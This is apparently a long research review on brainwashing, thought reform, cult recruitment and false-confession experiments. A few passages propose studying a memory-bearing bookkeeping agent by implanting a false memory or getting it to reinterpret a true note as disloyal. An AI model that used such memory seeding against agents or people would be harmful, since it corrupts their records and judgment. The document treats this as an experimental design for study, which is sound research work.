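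The soldiers whom Chinese forces captured in Korea went through a milder and cruder version of thought reform. Their captors greeted some of them with "Congratulations, you have been liberated", but hunger, cold and untreated illness killed more than 40% of the prisoners within six months. In the permanent camps, the Chinese separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader, recruited informers and banned religious services. Soldiers in the camps could trust hardly anyone, whereas a civilian in a Peking cell faced a united group that wanted to convert him. The soldiers also had to attend lectures, but one lecturer made a claim that American prisoners could recognize as false, that very few Americans owned their own cars. The Chinese interrogated some captured airmen separately and much more brutally to make them confess to germ warfare.

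### One prisoner's reform

Lifton's fullest account of the prison methods comes from a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent. Vincent had practised in China for 20 years when five men with revolvers arrested him on a street in Shanghai. He spent the next three and a half years in prison.

The prisoner's captors first took control of whom he saw and what he could learn. He shared a small cell with eight Chinese prisoners, who kept written records of his words and actions for the authorities. He read only Communist material. In the Korean camps, the Chinese delivered a soldier's mail only if it was harmless or contained bad news. When men asked about missing letters, the Chinese usually told them that none had come.

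The judge then demanded a confession. He questioned Vincent for ten hours without naming a crime, insisting that the government already knew everything. When Vincent said he was innocent, the judge had him chained at the wrists and ankles. Back in the cell, the others surrounded him and shouted accusations, which prisoners called "struggle". With his hands locked behind his back, he had to eat like a dog. On the second night he invented an American spy ring, but he couldn't supply consistent details and the judge rejected the story. On the third night he began to reconstruct every conversation he could remember from his 20 years in China. He went eight days and nights without sleep, and by the end he agreed to whatever number of "intelligences" the judge suggested.

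His captors built on each concession. After three weeks they had him list everyone he knew in China. Two weeks later, his descriptions of his friends had become denunciations. About two months after his arrest he began, dazed, to call his own past criminal. Camp officials used even smaller concessions. They had new arrivals sign a long list of rules, and months later might accuse a man of breaking one, such as by spitting in a forbidden place, and demand that he criticise himself in front of his company.

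Once Vincent started to accept his guilt, the guards suddenly took off the chains, let him sleep eight hours a night and gave him a chair during interrogations. Three times he objected, "This I didn't do", and they put the chains back on for two or three days. Soldiers who cooperated got extra food, cigarettes or a dove badge that let them move around more freely. The camps also gave food prizes for essays, and the most pro-Communist essay always won.

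For most of the next three years, Vincent spent 10 to 16 hours a day in group study. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist text, then each gave an opinion and criticised the others'. Keeping quiet counted as resistance, and so did taking part without conviction, for which the prisoners had names such as "window dressing" and "spreading a smokescreen". Vincent eventually became good at criticising other people. Meanwhile, the judge had him revise his confession until it was reduced to eight crimes, and he read the final version aloud for a recording. The court gave him a three-year sentence, counted it as already served, and expelled him from China.

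### Rewriting a life

Before his arrest, Vincent had told an American correspondent that the Communist army's artillery was drawn by horses, and had told another man the price of shoes. Both conversations took place, but in prison he learned to judge them from the "people's standpoint", which treated news, information and intelligence as the same thing. The remark about horses became military intelligence, and the price of shoes became economic intelligence. His captors then had him add the false claim that an American attaché had sent him to collect this intelligence.

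Members of the Chinese study groups each wrote a detailed life story, or dictated one if they couldn't write, and the group searched it for "reactionary" tendencies. In Korea, interrogators went through soldiers' life stories and blamed any misfortune on the American political system. Schein reports that this explanation appealed to drifters and to men who had joined the army because they couldn't find a satisfactory career.

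In this method, the prisoner does much of the persuading himself as he writes. He searches his memory for anything that fits the charge, and each draft adds to his case against himself. Some of the guilt may also be deserved. Schein found that Western prisoners came to see that the way they had lived, such as mixing mainly with embassy staff, reflected real prejudices.

An implanted memory adds an event to a person's past, whereas thought reform mostly kept the events and changed what they meant to the prisoner. Participants in the mall studies could learn that they had never got lost. Vincent really had mentioned the horses, so correcting his view of the conversation meant persuading him that it wasn't spying.

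Prisoners were more resistant to outright invention. According to Hinkle and Wolff, they usually balked at confessing to absurd and untrue acts, and tended to retract such confessions afterwards. But some accepted a confession once the interrogator had removed the most absurd parts, even though the rest was still plainly untrue. Vincent said of his confession, "your invention becomes a reality", but he also described "a special kind of belief", in which he wasn't fully convinced and accepted the story to avoid trouble. We can't tell from his interviews whether he remembered spying, believed that he had been a spy, or had just stopped arguing.

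These cases suggest that an experimenter could also seed an agent's memory by getting the agent to reinterpret a true event. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's store contains a true note that it once reported a late invoice. The experimenter could leave the note unchanged and get the agent to write a review of it that describes the report as disloyal. The prisoners' resistance to invention is a reason to try this, but only a direct comparison would show whether it changes a model's behaviour more than inventing an event such as the disaster of 12 March.

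### How Schein and Lifton explained it

Schein explained the changes with a model that he took from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. It has three stages:

- **Unfreezing** weakens whatever holds a person's beliefs in place. Hunger and lack of sleep wore down the prisoner's body, isolation removed his friends, and cellmates attacked his picture of himself. They pointed out to priests, for example, that missions employed Chinese people as cooks and houseboys.
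- **Changing** starts when the prisoner comes to see a cellmate as a real person who has found a way out. He tries to understand how this cellmate sees him, and applies the same standard to his own past.
- **Refreezing** makes the change last. It depends on whether the new attitudes fit the person's other values, and on whether people at home support them.

Schein thought the group of cellmates was the most important influence on a prisoner. Having several cellmates made it more likely that the prisoner would find one similar enough to identify with, and that another would see through his excuses. Schein also thought a unanimous group was "virtually impossible to resist", citing Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. That overstates Asch's results, because Asch's volunteers went along with a unanimous wrong answer only about a third of the time. The volunteers were also strangers who spent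 an hour together, so the experiments can't show how a year in a cell would affect someone.

The model is a helpful description but hard to test. The clearest sign that a prisoner had "unfrozen" was that he later changed, so almost any outcome would fit it. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) also found that differences between prisons, and between prisoners' lives before their arrest, affected the outcome as much as the methods the prisons shared.

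Lifton described the surroundings instead of the stages. He identified eight themes, all of which Vincent's interviews can illustrate.

| Theme | Meaning | Vincent's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Those in charge control what people hear and say | He saw lists of plentiful Soviet food in prison, and heard of shortages only after his release |
| Mystical manipulation | They provoke behaviour that is supposed to look spontaneous | He had to volunteer his "wrong thoughts", and five or six of them counted as progress |
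| Demand for purity | People must rid themselves of every trace of evil | If he took up too much room while asleep, it was "imperialistic expansion" |
| Cult of confession | Confessing becomes good in itself | After two years he added to his crimes to show that he trusted the people |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is both moral law and scientific fact | When he wondered why China had not seized all capitalist property, cellmates argued until he gave in |
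| Loading the language | Stock phrases take the place of thought | Everyday news became "intelligence" |
| Doctrine over person | The doctrine outweighs a person's own experience | His 20 years as a doctor became a cover for spying |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist | He heard that men who "resisted" had been shot |

Lifton meant these themes as criteria for judging any environment, and he applied them to cults in *Cult Formation* (1981). They are less useful for predicting who will change, because Lifton did not measure them separately, and a strict school or religious order might show several of them without converting anybody.

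### Ordinary police pressure

Hinkle and Wolff traced the methods to old police practice. The Russian tsars' secret police held suspects indefinitely in hunger and filth and questioned them continuously. The Soviet police refined these techniques, and after 1949 Soviet advisers helped train the Chinese police. Hinkle and Wolff found no evidence that psychologists or other scientists had helped develop the Chinese methods. The Chinese mainly added the group cell and the aim of permanently changing prisoners' attitudes.

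The sociologist Albert Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, came to a similar conclusion. Of the 235 American airmen whom the Chinese returned, about half had faced some attempt to extract a false confession. Biderman found "nothing new or spectacular" in what had happened to them, and sorted the pressure into eight methods:

- isolation
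- control of what the prisoner could see and attend to
- exhaustion
- threats
- occasional kindness
- displays of total power
- degradation
- enforcement of trivial rules

He left out torture because it was neither necessary nor especially effective, and attempts that involved violence were particularly likely to fail. By contrast, when a prisoner was forced to stand for days, the pain seemed to come from his own body, so he used up his strength struggling against himself. The interrogator could also truthfully say that nobody had touched the prisoner.

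These methods made prisoners compliant, but they still had to learn what to say. Biderman saw this as a teaching problem, which the interrogators made harder by rarely stating what they wanted. Airmen had to guess, using loosely related events from their own lives to describe things that had never happened. Some attempts to get a confession took a long time partly because the prisoner couldn't work out what the interrogator wanted. North Korean interrogators, who demanded a particular statement, got false confessions faster.

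Biderman and Lifton studied people in different settings, which may be why their verdicts seem at odds. Biderman wrote about airmen under interrogation. Lifton, who called thought reform one of the most powerful attempts at human manipulation ever made, wrote about people who had spent months or years in reform groups. Hinkle and Wolff covered both settings and found familiar police methods in the interrogations and something more distinctive in the group cell.

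Also in 1957, I. E. Farber, Harry Harlow and Louis Jolyon West proposed that prisoners gave in because of "debility, dependency and dread". Debility came from hunger, illness and exhaustion. Prisoners became dependent because their captors controlled everything they needed, and unpredictable moments of relief kept their hopes alive. Dread was the constant fear of pain, death or never going home. In this condition any relief is a powerful reward, so captors can train a prisoner by granting it when he obeys. The theory accounts for prisoners' compliance better than for any change in their beliefs. The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* advised readers to distrust anyone who explained brainwashing through simple physiological or psychological concepts.

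### How good is the evidence?

Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He met many of the Westerners within days of their release, when their memories were fresh but some were still frightened and confused. One of them, Vincent, first suspected that Lifton was a Communist, and later that he worked for an "imperialist organization". Most of the Chinese interviewees had left the mainland years earlier, often because they disliked thought reform, so few of them were people it had won over. At first they tended to recite anti-Communist clichés, which Lifton attributed partly to a custom of telling listeners what they want to hear.

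Schein and colleagues interviewed only 15 Americans, three to five years after their imprisonment. They chose people who had experienced thought reform at full force rather than a representative sample, which is reasonable for studying how the process worked but can't show how often it succeeded. The main studies agree with one another, but they are less independent than they might seem, because so few Westerners had been through the process that some of the same people may appear in more than one study.

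The American government had a stake in most of this research. Biderman worked for the Air Force, and Hinkle and Wolff were consultants to the Department of Defense. The Asia Foundation, which paid for the first seven months of Lifton's work in Hong Kong, was secretly receiving money from the CIA. The finding that the methods were ordinary is more credible because it would have been of little use to sponsors who wanted to frighten the public. But it also suited a military that had to explain why some of its men had confessed. Returning airmen also had reason to stress how hard they had resisted, because the researchers interviewing them came from the service that could punish them.

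## How many people were converted, and did it last?

More than 4,000 American prisoners came home from the Korean War, and the armed forces investigated what they had done in captivity, so the figures cover more people than Lifton's and Schein's interviews. The investigators mostly counted compliance, though, and few of the men seem to have believed what they said or signed.

### Collaboration in the Korean camps

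Estimates of how many American prisoners collaborated range from 10% to 70%. Schein thought these figures were close to meaningless, because each depended on what the investigator chose to count. Informing on a friend counted as collaboration, and some definitions also included signing a petition for peace. Many men did such things without foreseeing how their actions would look at home. The Chinese also sent a prisoner's letters to his family only if they contained some peace propaganda.

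The highest estimates are the least reliable. In 1957 an Air Force surgeon, Colonel John Booth, told a civic club in North Carolina that about 70% of the captured Americans had become traitors. According to the press report *Brainwashing in Korea*, he also said that about half of 8,000 prisoners had lain down and died, mostly of "broken hearts". In *Former American Prisoners of War (POWs)*, Klein, Wells and Somers (2005) give the official figures as 7,140 captured and 2,701 dead, or 38%. Biderman's book *March to Calumny* later attacked the high estimates. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, he argued that officials who wanted stricter discipline had grossly exaggerated the problem, and that the prisoners had behaved about as well as prisoners generally do.

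A research team led by the psychologist Julius Segal made a more careful count from the files of 3,323 Army returnees.

| Group | Who belonged to it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participators | Men recommended for court martial or dishonourable discharge | 15% |
| Resisters | Men recommended for a decoration, or with at least two known acts of resistance | 5% |
| Middle men | Men with little or nothing against them, or with conflicting reports | 80% |

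The middle group, which included most prisoners, was passive. Schein describes these men as withdrawing into themselves, cooperating as much as they had to and trying not to help the propaganda effort. A stricter standard also gives a figure lower than 15%. *POW* (1955), by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, reports that the services found at most 192 of 4,428 survivors, about 4%, chargeable with serious offences against their comrades or their country.

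Segal's team then compared 238 participators with 138 resisters. The two groups were similar in age, education, rank, religion and home region, but the team judged that promises of reward had influenced 92% of the participators and only 10% of the resisters. If the team based this judgment on the same reports used to sort the men into groups, the contrast is partly circular.

More than three-quarters of the participators had faced little or no threat or physical abuse, and only 3% had suffered severe mistreatment. The resisters were treated worst, so more abuse went with less collaboration. This doesn't show that pressure was useless, because the captors had no need to threaten a man who was already cooperating.

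Compliance was much higher among prisoners whom the captors singled out for a confession. The Defense Advisory Committee counted 78 men whom the captors put under duress to confess to germ warfare, and 38 of them signed. All 25 Westerners Lifton interviewed had confessed to something incriminating, after two days to several weeks. One of them, an Italian priest he calls Father Luca, had expected his arrest and resolved to say nothing false, but after two weeks he was willing to say almost anything. Lifton's interviewees were not typical, however, and Schein reports that China released many prisoners who apparently never made a damaging confession.

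### The men who refused to go home

Schein put ideological conversion among the prisoners of war at "virtually none", and the Defense Advisory Committee called the share of sincere converts "infinitesimal". Neither gave a count, and the closest figure is the number of Americans who chose to stay with their captors when the war ended. At first 23 refused to go home, but two changed their minds. Klein and colleagues compared the remaining 21 with 4,418 who returned, so about one survivor in 211 stayed, or 0.5%.

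These 21 men alarmed Americans out of proportion to their number. In a 2025 interview about her book *The Instability of Truth*, the historian of science Rebecca Lemov recalls that CIA director Allen Dulles declared they had been converted against their will. But the men could have had other reasons for refusing to go home. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and had cause to fear a court martial. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, later said he stayed to escape racism in the United States.

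The Defense Advisory Committee notes that during the American Civil War about 3,170 Union prisoners joined the Confederate forces, and about 5,452 Confederate prisoners joined the Union army. Based on Klein and colleagues' figures for the number of men captured, that is about 2.5% of prisoners on each side. This is five times the rate in Korea, even though the Civil War prisoners were not put through thought reform. Enlisting with the enemy let them leave prison camps where they might otherwise have died.

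The prisoners held by United Nations forces in Korea are an even stronger reason not to treat refusal to go home as evidence of conversion. *The Hijacked War*, a history of the dispute over repatriation, reports that two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan and only a third returned to Communist China. If refusal measured brainwashing, the UN camps would have been about 140 times as effective as the Chinese ones. But many of those prisoners had served in Nationalist armies before the Communists took them over, and anti-Communist prisoners controlled some of the compounds and used violence against men who wanted to return.

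The Department of the Army's *Communist interrogation indoctrination, and exploitation of prisoners of war* (1956) concluded that research by several government agencies had not found one conclusively documented case of an American prisoner being brainwashed in Korea. A year earlier, the Defense Advisory Committee had said that captors used brainwashing to get some of the confessions. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the committee used the word for a kind of treatment, described as mental and physical torture, while the Army's conclusion makes most sense as a claim about the result. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* (1956) called "brainwashing" "an unfortunate term" and discouraged its uncritical use.

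### What became of the civilians

A few of the civilians came out of prison defending their captors. One told reporters in Hong Kong that an innocent person could never be arrested in China. Schein and colleagues found no evidence that any of the released prisoners had committed the crimes they confessed to. They distinguished several kinds of response based on follow-up interviews.

| Response | On release | Later |
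|---|---|---|
| No visible influence | Had refused to confess | Unchanged, or more hostile to Communism |
| General disturbance | Confused or tense, with no new beliefs | Restless and emotionally numb, sometimes for a long time |
| Limited compliance | Calm, and open about having signed something they thought technically true | Little guilt, and little anger at individual captors |
| Extensive compliance | Had signed confessions they knew to be false | Ashamed; some hid from publicity and others campaigned against Communism |
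| Beliefs grafted on | Praised their captors in stock phrases, over and over | Abandoned the beliefs within a few weeks to a year |
| Beliefs partly or wholly absorbed | Said similar things, but with less jargon and more calm | Kept judging by the new standards, or wavered |

Schein and colleagues gave no numbers for these groups but described the first and the last two as very small. Brainwashing rarely succeeded, even among the few Westerners who had gone through the full process, if success means that they still held Communist attitudes and repeated the confession after release.

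On the day they crossed into Hong Kong, people in the last two groups looked much alike. An observer might have noticed that some clung to their phrases more anxiously than others, but only after months at home was it clear whose beliefs would last. Signed confessions were no better a guide, because two prisoners could sign identical ones, one as a cynical bargain and the other because he had come to believe he was guilty.

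The beliefs that lasted were also vaguer than the ones the captors had taught. The most influenced former prisoners had come to care more about the poor and less about money and success. Some felt guilty about small indulgences, such as buying prints for the wall, and dropped old friends they now found frivolous. They criticised American politics openly. But Schein and colleagues found no one whose basic loyalty had shifted to the Communists, and thought the former prisoners' politics had moved somewhat to the left. The Chinese authorities wanted obedience and commitment to the Party, and by that standard the programme had failed with all of these Americans.

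Lifton revisited many of his Western interviewees a few years after their release and also found very few lasting converts. A Jesuit he calls Father Simon still sympathised with the Communists, though he had remained a priest.

### Who kept the new beliefs?

According to Schein and colleagues, lasting change seemed more likely in prisoners who tended to feel guilty about their social privileges and had not yet committed themselves to a cause or a group. These prisoners were often between 25 and 35. Prisoners aged 40 to 55 sometimes confessed but seldom changed their attitudes, and the oldest were the least likely to do either. Speaking Chinese also seemed to make lasting change more likely, since so much of the pressure consisted of conversation. One prisoner who learned the language in jail found his cellmates' attacks much harder to bear afterward.

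What a prisoner had seen of the Communists before his arrest also mattered. People who had watched disciplined troops take over a city could believe the Communists were honest reformers. Seeing a single act of brutality could almost "inoculate" someone, because afterwards he found nothing the Communists said credible. Seeing incompetence had a similar effect. Soldiers in one small town arrested a medical missionary for espionage because they mistook some staplers for telegraph keys and a transformer for a radio transmitter. He decided they were hopeless, and he never changed his mind in prison.

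Lifton thought the most susceptible people had grown up with little trust, amid chaos or under a domineering parent, and so could not tolerate confusion as adults. The people who resisted best had a stronger sense of who they were, whatever that identity was.

These are hypotheses from a few dozen interviews, and Schein and colleagues describe their own that way. Several of the characteristics also occurred together. Younger people had fewer commitments, and nearly all the successful cases came from the Peking prison, which had both the most skilled staff and the most thorough use of group cells. Fifteen people are too few to show which of these made the difference. Lifton's account is also weaker because he heard about the prisoners' childhoods after he knew how they had turned out.

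### Workshops with an open door

In the 1970s, American and European critics began to accuse new religious movements of brainwashing their members. The best-studied of these movements is the Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, whose followers were known as "Moonies". It recruited young adults through residential workshops of lectures, discussion and intense friendliness. Nobody locked them in, so the workshops meet Schein's definition of coercive persuasion only if something else made it impossible to leave.

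In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker reported what happened to 1,017 people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten never joined the movement, some 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still full-time members two years later. Barker also found that the people who seemed most fragile or suggestible were more likely to turn the movement down or leave quickly than to stay.

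The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 people who began the church's 21-day workshops in the United States, and published the results in 1980. Within two days 74 had left. Another 21 dropped out later, and nine joined, or 9%, which is close to Barker's figure. Those who dropped out later had come to feel about as close to the group as the joiners did and accepted its beliefs to a similar degree, but they had stronger ties to people outside it.

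These figures rule out an irresistible technique, but it may still have been a strong one. People who agree to spend a weekend with a religious group are already more interested than most, but it is still remarkable for 8% of them to give up their jobs or studies for it, even briefly. No comparison group heard the same lectures without the friendliness and the long days, so we can't tell from the counts how much the setting added. We also can't tell much from a high dropout rate about how strongly the technique affected those who stayed. Gambling, for example, has a strong hold on some people even though most gamblers never develop a problem.

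Most members left by themselves, which is strong evidence against the claim, often made by parents and lawyers, that they could not leave without outside help. In 1984 the sociologist Stuart Wright reported on 45 people who had left such movements voluntarily. Two-thirds said they were wiser for the experience, and only 9% said they had been duped or brainwashed. Other studies included people who had left through "deprogramming", in which relatives hired someone to argue them out of their beliefs and sometimes had them abducted. These people were much more likely to speak of brainwashing than those who had left by themselves. They may have had worse experiences, or learned that account of their past from the deprogrammers.

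### Does brainwashing exist?

In the 1980s, former members sued religious groups, and courts had to decide whether psychologists could testify about brainwashing. The most prominent expert witness was Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had tested returning prisoners of war with Schein in the 1950s. The American Psychological Association (APA) asked her to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. In May 1987, the APA board responsible for the task force declined to accept its report, saying the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur".

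The same memorandum said that the board did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, though opponents of the concept have often presented the rejection of the report as a ruling that brainwashing is a myth. Singer and her supporters could fairly reply that rejecting the report did not refute the theory, but they still had to produce the evidence. In 1990 a federal court in California refused to admit testimony on the subject from Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe, on the ground that the scientific community did not generally accept their theory as applied to religious groups.

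The psychologist Dick Anthony and the sociologists Thomas Robbins and James Richardson made the fullest case against the concept. Anthony and Robbins argued that the courtroom theory relied on the authority of Schein and Lifton but contradicted their results. Schein and Lifton had studied captives and found few converts. The courtroom theory described people who were free to go but had supposedly lost the power to choose, which was closer to Edward Hunter's journalism. Richardson added that recruits were often looking for a new way of life and tried several groups before settling on one or none.

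Singer and Ofshe answered that the newer groups worked differently. In their view, Chinese judges attacked prisoners' political opinions, while religious groups could attack recruits' sense of self, and recruits would be less aware of any need to resist. This is possible, but if it were true, the newer groups should have converted more people than the Chinese prisons did, and members should have found it hard to leave. Barker's counts of people who left make it hard to argue that most members had such difficulty.

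Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who had studied communes, thought his colleagues were wrong to reject the idea of brainwashing entirely. From 1997 he argued that it explains why some committed members stay in a group when they would otherwise leave, though it has little to do with recruitment. On his account, a group can change a member so deeply that leaving feels like self-destruction, and the member is then free to leave only in the sense that nobody physically prevents it. He called this an increase in "exit costs".

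The attrition figures don't contradict this version, because it concerns a small core of members rather than everyone who attended the workshops. It is also harder to test. If researchers count only those who stay as brainwashed, no number of departures could contradict the theory. They would have to identify the brainwashed members in advance and then see whether they leave less often than other members. They would also need to account for the practical difficulties of leaving, since someone who has given the group her savings, married inside it and lost touch with her parents has good reasons to stay even if she no longer believes its teachings.

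In a recent history, Lemov argues that brainwashing is real and has outlived the Cold War in cults, social media and companion chatbots. In her view, it works on emotions more than ideas, often by exploiting old trauma, so intelligence offers no protection. Segal's comparison gives her some support, since education did not distinguish resisters from participators. Schein and colleagues thought a realistic understanding of how Communists operated helped people resist, but that reflects experience more than intelligence. Lemov's examples show what extreme persuasion can look like, but they can't show how often it works because she starts from people who changed.

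### When the surroundings change

Lemov discusses Patricia Hearst, the newspaper heiress whom a small band of radicals kidnapped in 1974, when she was 19. Two months later a security camera filmed her helping them rob a bank. She said afterwards, "I accommodated my thoughts to coincide with theirs." When the police caught her the following year, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla". Within months she was back among her family and lawyers and had renounced the group.

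Many of the released prisoners followed a similar course. Several of the Americans who had defended their captors while in Hong Kong thought it over at home and wondered how they could ever have believed what they had said. Schein and colleagues expected that what the waverers came to believe would also depend on the people around them. Beliefs showed the same dependence on surroundings in China, on a much larger scale. Thought reform had produced massive outward conformity, yet Schein notes that when Mao invited criticism in his "Hundred Flowers" speech, people responded with a burst of it.

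People partly choose their company, so this evidence doesn't prove that their surroundings caused the beliefs to last or fade. Galanter's late leavers may have had something else in common besides friends outside. The same problem affects the best long-term study of the question, which involved no coercion. In the 1930s, Theodore Newcomb found that students from conservative families became more liberal at Bennington College in Vermont. Most were still liberal some 25 years later. They had tended to choose spouses and friends who shared their views, and this company then preserved those views.

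Supportive surroundings were also not always necessary or sufficient for a conversion to last. A few of the former prisoners kept their new principles despite hostility to them in America. The 21 soldiers who stayed behind had ample support for Communism in China, but Klein and colleagues report that 19 eventually left for Western countries, one died and one remained. Those who left could have done so without losing their faith, because China was poor and their families were elsewhere.

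The text that loads at the start of each session is the closest thing a memory-bearing agent has to surroundings. This is an inference, but it suggests how to test durability. While the note about 12 March keeps loading, the bookkeeping agent is like a prisoner still in the cell. An experimenter could delete the note and then, following Schein's example, let the agent work among ordinary records for a while before testing it again.

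## What part do fatigue, isolation and fear play?

A prisoner in a Peking cell was hungry, exhausted, frightened and cut off from his friends while his cellmates argued with him. Because he faced these pressures together, his case can't show how much each one contributed, even if "debility, dependency and dread" describes the mixture fairly. From the 1950s, psychologists tried applying one pressure at a time to volunteers. Their results are relevant to AI agents because agents have no bodies, so they should lack any part of human suggestibility that depends on having one.

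### Propaganda in the dark

In the early 1950s, Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie on a cot and do nothing. They wore frosted goggles and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips, and heard little except a fan. The technique began as an attempt to reproduce some of the conditions of brainwashing, according to *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (Suedfeld, 1963).

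William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott played recorded propaganda for belief in poltergeists and telekinesis to 14 isolated students and 17 controls. Both groups could then ask to hear the recordings again. Nine of the isolated students did, compared with two of the controls, even though the experimenters paid the controls extra for each repeat. Both groups moved towards belief in the paranormal, and the isolated students moved further. But the isolated students had also heard more of the propaganda, so isolation may have made them easier to persuade, or it may only have made them bored enough to keep listening.

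The US Army paid for a larger test. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) chose at random which volunteer soldiers would spend up to four days in dark, soundproof cubicles. After two days, 45 isolated men and 64 controls could play a three-minute recording about Turkey and its people as often as they liked. Each man heard the version, favourable or hostile, that contradicted his existing opinion. The isolated men again asked for more repeats, but their opinions did not change more than the controls' did.

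Myers and colleagues nevertheless listed "increased susceptibility to influence" among the effects of isolation, mainly because of how the less intelligent men responded. Averaging their published subgroup figures gives a different result.

| Average shift towards the recording | Isolated | Not isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Men with higher intelligence scores | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Men with lower intelligence scores | 4.3 | 4.6 |

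The isolated men with lower scores moved about as far as the controls, but those with higher scores hardly moved. Myers and colleagues suspected that the higher scorers had noticed the attempt to influence them and resisted it. The pattern was statistically weak. The results may also omit some of the men whom isolation affected most, because more than a third of those sent to the cubicles over the whole project asked to leave early.

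A test of group pressure gave a similar result. After three days, 39 isolated men and 40 controls counted bursts of tones while recorded voices, supposedly other soldiers, sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. The men went along with the wrong answer about 30% of the time, and isolation made no clear difference overall. It did seem to matter for men who had lower intelligence scores and had also struggled with the task beforehand.

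Suedfeld thought the Turkey experiment had failed because the men already held opposing views and could tell that someone wanted to change them. To avoid both problems, Suedfeld chose 60 students who were neutral about Turks and told them the study was about learning. Everyone heard the same passage once, a strong argument in favour of Turks followed by a slightly weaker one against. After about a day of darkness and silence, the isolated students were 2.5 points more favourable to Turks than before, on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 0.3 points for the controls.

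Because both groups heard the passage only once, extra listening can't explain this difference. The result is better evidence than the McGill study that isolation itself can make people easier to persuade. But the students had no firm opinion to give up, and Suedfeld measured the change within minutes, while they were still in the dark.

People may also be more open to a message they want to believe. Suedfeld describes a 1961 experiment in which Gibby and Adams kept psychiatric patients in darkness and silence for four hours, then played them a tape saying they were more likeable and worthwhile than they thought. Their opinions of themselves rose more than those of patients who had only the tape, only the isolation, or neither. None of these experiments showed isolation reversing a firm belief, which was the aim of the Chinese programme.

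### The crashed computer

People can come to believe a false accusation without being isolated or exhausted. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type letters that another person read aloud, and warned them not to press the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. All were innocent, and at first all denied it.

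Kassin and Kiechel varied whether the letters were read quickly or slowly, and whether the person reading them claimed to have seen the student press the key or said she had seen nothing. The experimenter then asked the student to sign a confession. To find out whether students believed they had pressed the key, the researchers listened to what they told a stranger in the waiting room. Later, the experimenter asked them to reconstruct what had happened, and noted whether they invented details such as which hand had hit the key.

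| | Signed | Told the stranger they had done it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow typing, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast typing, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow typing, witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast typing, witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

This experiment separates compliance from conversion more clearly than most. Among students who typed fast with no witness against them, 65% signed, but only 12% told the stranger they had done it. The false witness increased both signing and belief. Most of the invented details came from students who had typed fast and also had a witness against them, probably because they had good reason to be unsure which keys they had hit and someone else seemed to know.

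Later work confirmed that people confess in this situation, though not always at such high rates. PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights* reports that when Jennifer Perillo and Kassin repeated the test, a quarter of innocent participants confessed without any witness. A bigger limitation is that the "crime" was accidentally hitting a key, which anyone can do without noticing, so believing the accusation may have been quite reasonable.

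Russano and colleagues (2005) therefore accused students of deliberately helping another student with a problem meant to be solved alone, which they would know if they had done. Only 6% of the innocent students signed a confession when the interrogator used no special tactics, but 43% did when the interrogator both played down the offence and offered a deal. These students had little reason to doubt their memories, so most of those who confessed were probably just complying.

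### Giving up one's own memory

In 1982, the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson and the psychiatrist James MacKeith used the term "memory distrust" for a state in which people doubt their memory so much that they rely on someone else's account. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the case of Peter Reilly, who was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. After hours of questioning, the police told him he had failed a lie-detector test, which they presented as infallible.

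Reilly first lost confidence, saying, "This test is giving me doubts right now." Some hours later he still remembered nothing, but he concluded, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He described a vivid memory of cutting his mother's throat with a razor only after that. A court convicted him, but he was soon released and exonerated.

In this sequence, the belief came before the memory. Once Reilly accepted that his memory had a gap, he could no longer treat not remembering the killing as evidence of his innocence. He could then search for images that fitted the accusation and mistake them for memories, much as people do in implantation studies, though he had a stronger reason to search than someone trying to recall a trip to the mall.

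Such beliefs vary greatly in how long they last. The sociologists Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo preferred to call these "persuaded" confessions because the belief is often temporary. But in Iceland in the 1970s, five suspects came to believe they were guilty after police questioned them at length in solitary confinement, and their belief lasted from a month to several years. In Nebraska, a police psychologist suggested to murder suspects that they had repressed their memories of the crime. DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, but two still had vivid "memories" of it.

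These cases show what can happen but not how often. Kassin and colleagues report that 13% of the exonerated people in one American register had confessed. But the register leaves out innocent people who haven't been exonerated, and most false confessions don't involve a false memory. Fatigue and isolation probably made memory distrust worse for Reilly and the Icelandic suspects, but they can't be essential to it, since Kassin and Kiechel produced a mild version in students within minutes.

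### A night without sleep

*How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* cites an analysis in which interrogations that led to proven false confessions lasted an average of 16 hours. Long interrogations tire suspects, but they also give the police more time to argue, so the figure alone doesn't show that fatigue contributes to false confessions.

Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, tested tiredness more directly with a version of the computer task. They repeatedly warned 88 students not to press the Escape key. About a week after the first session, half of the students slept for eight hours in the laboratory and the other half stayed up all night. In the morning, the researchers asked all of them to read and sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key during the first session. If a student refused to sign, the researchers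 asked once more.

| | Rested | No sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Signed after either request | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

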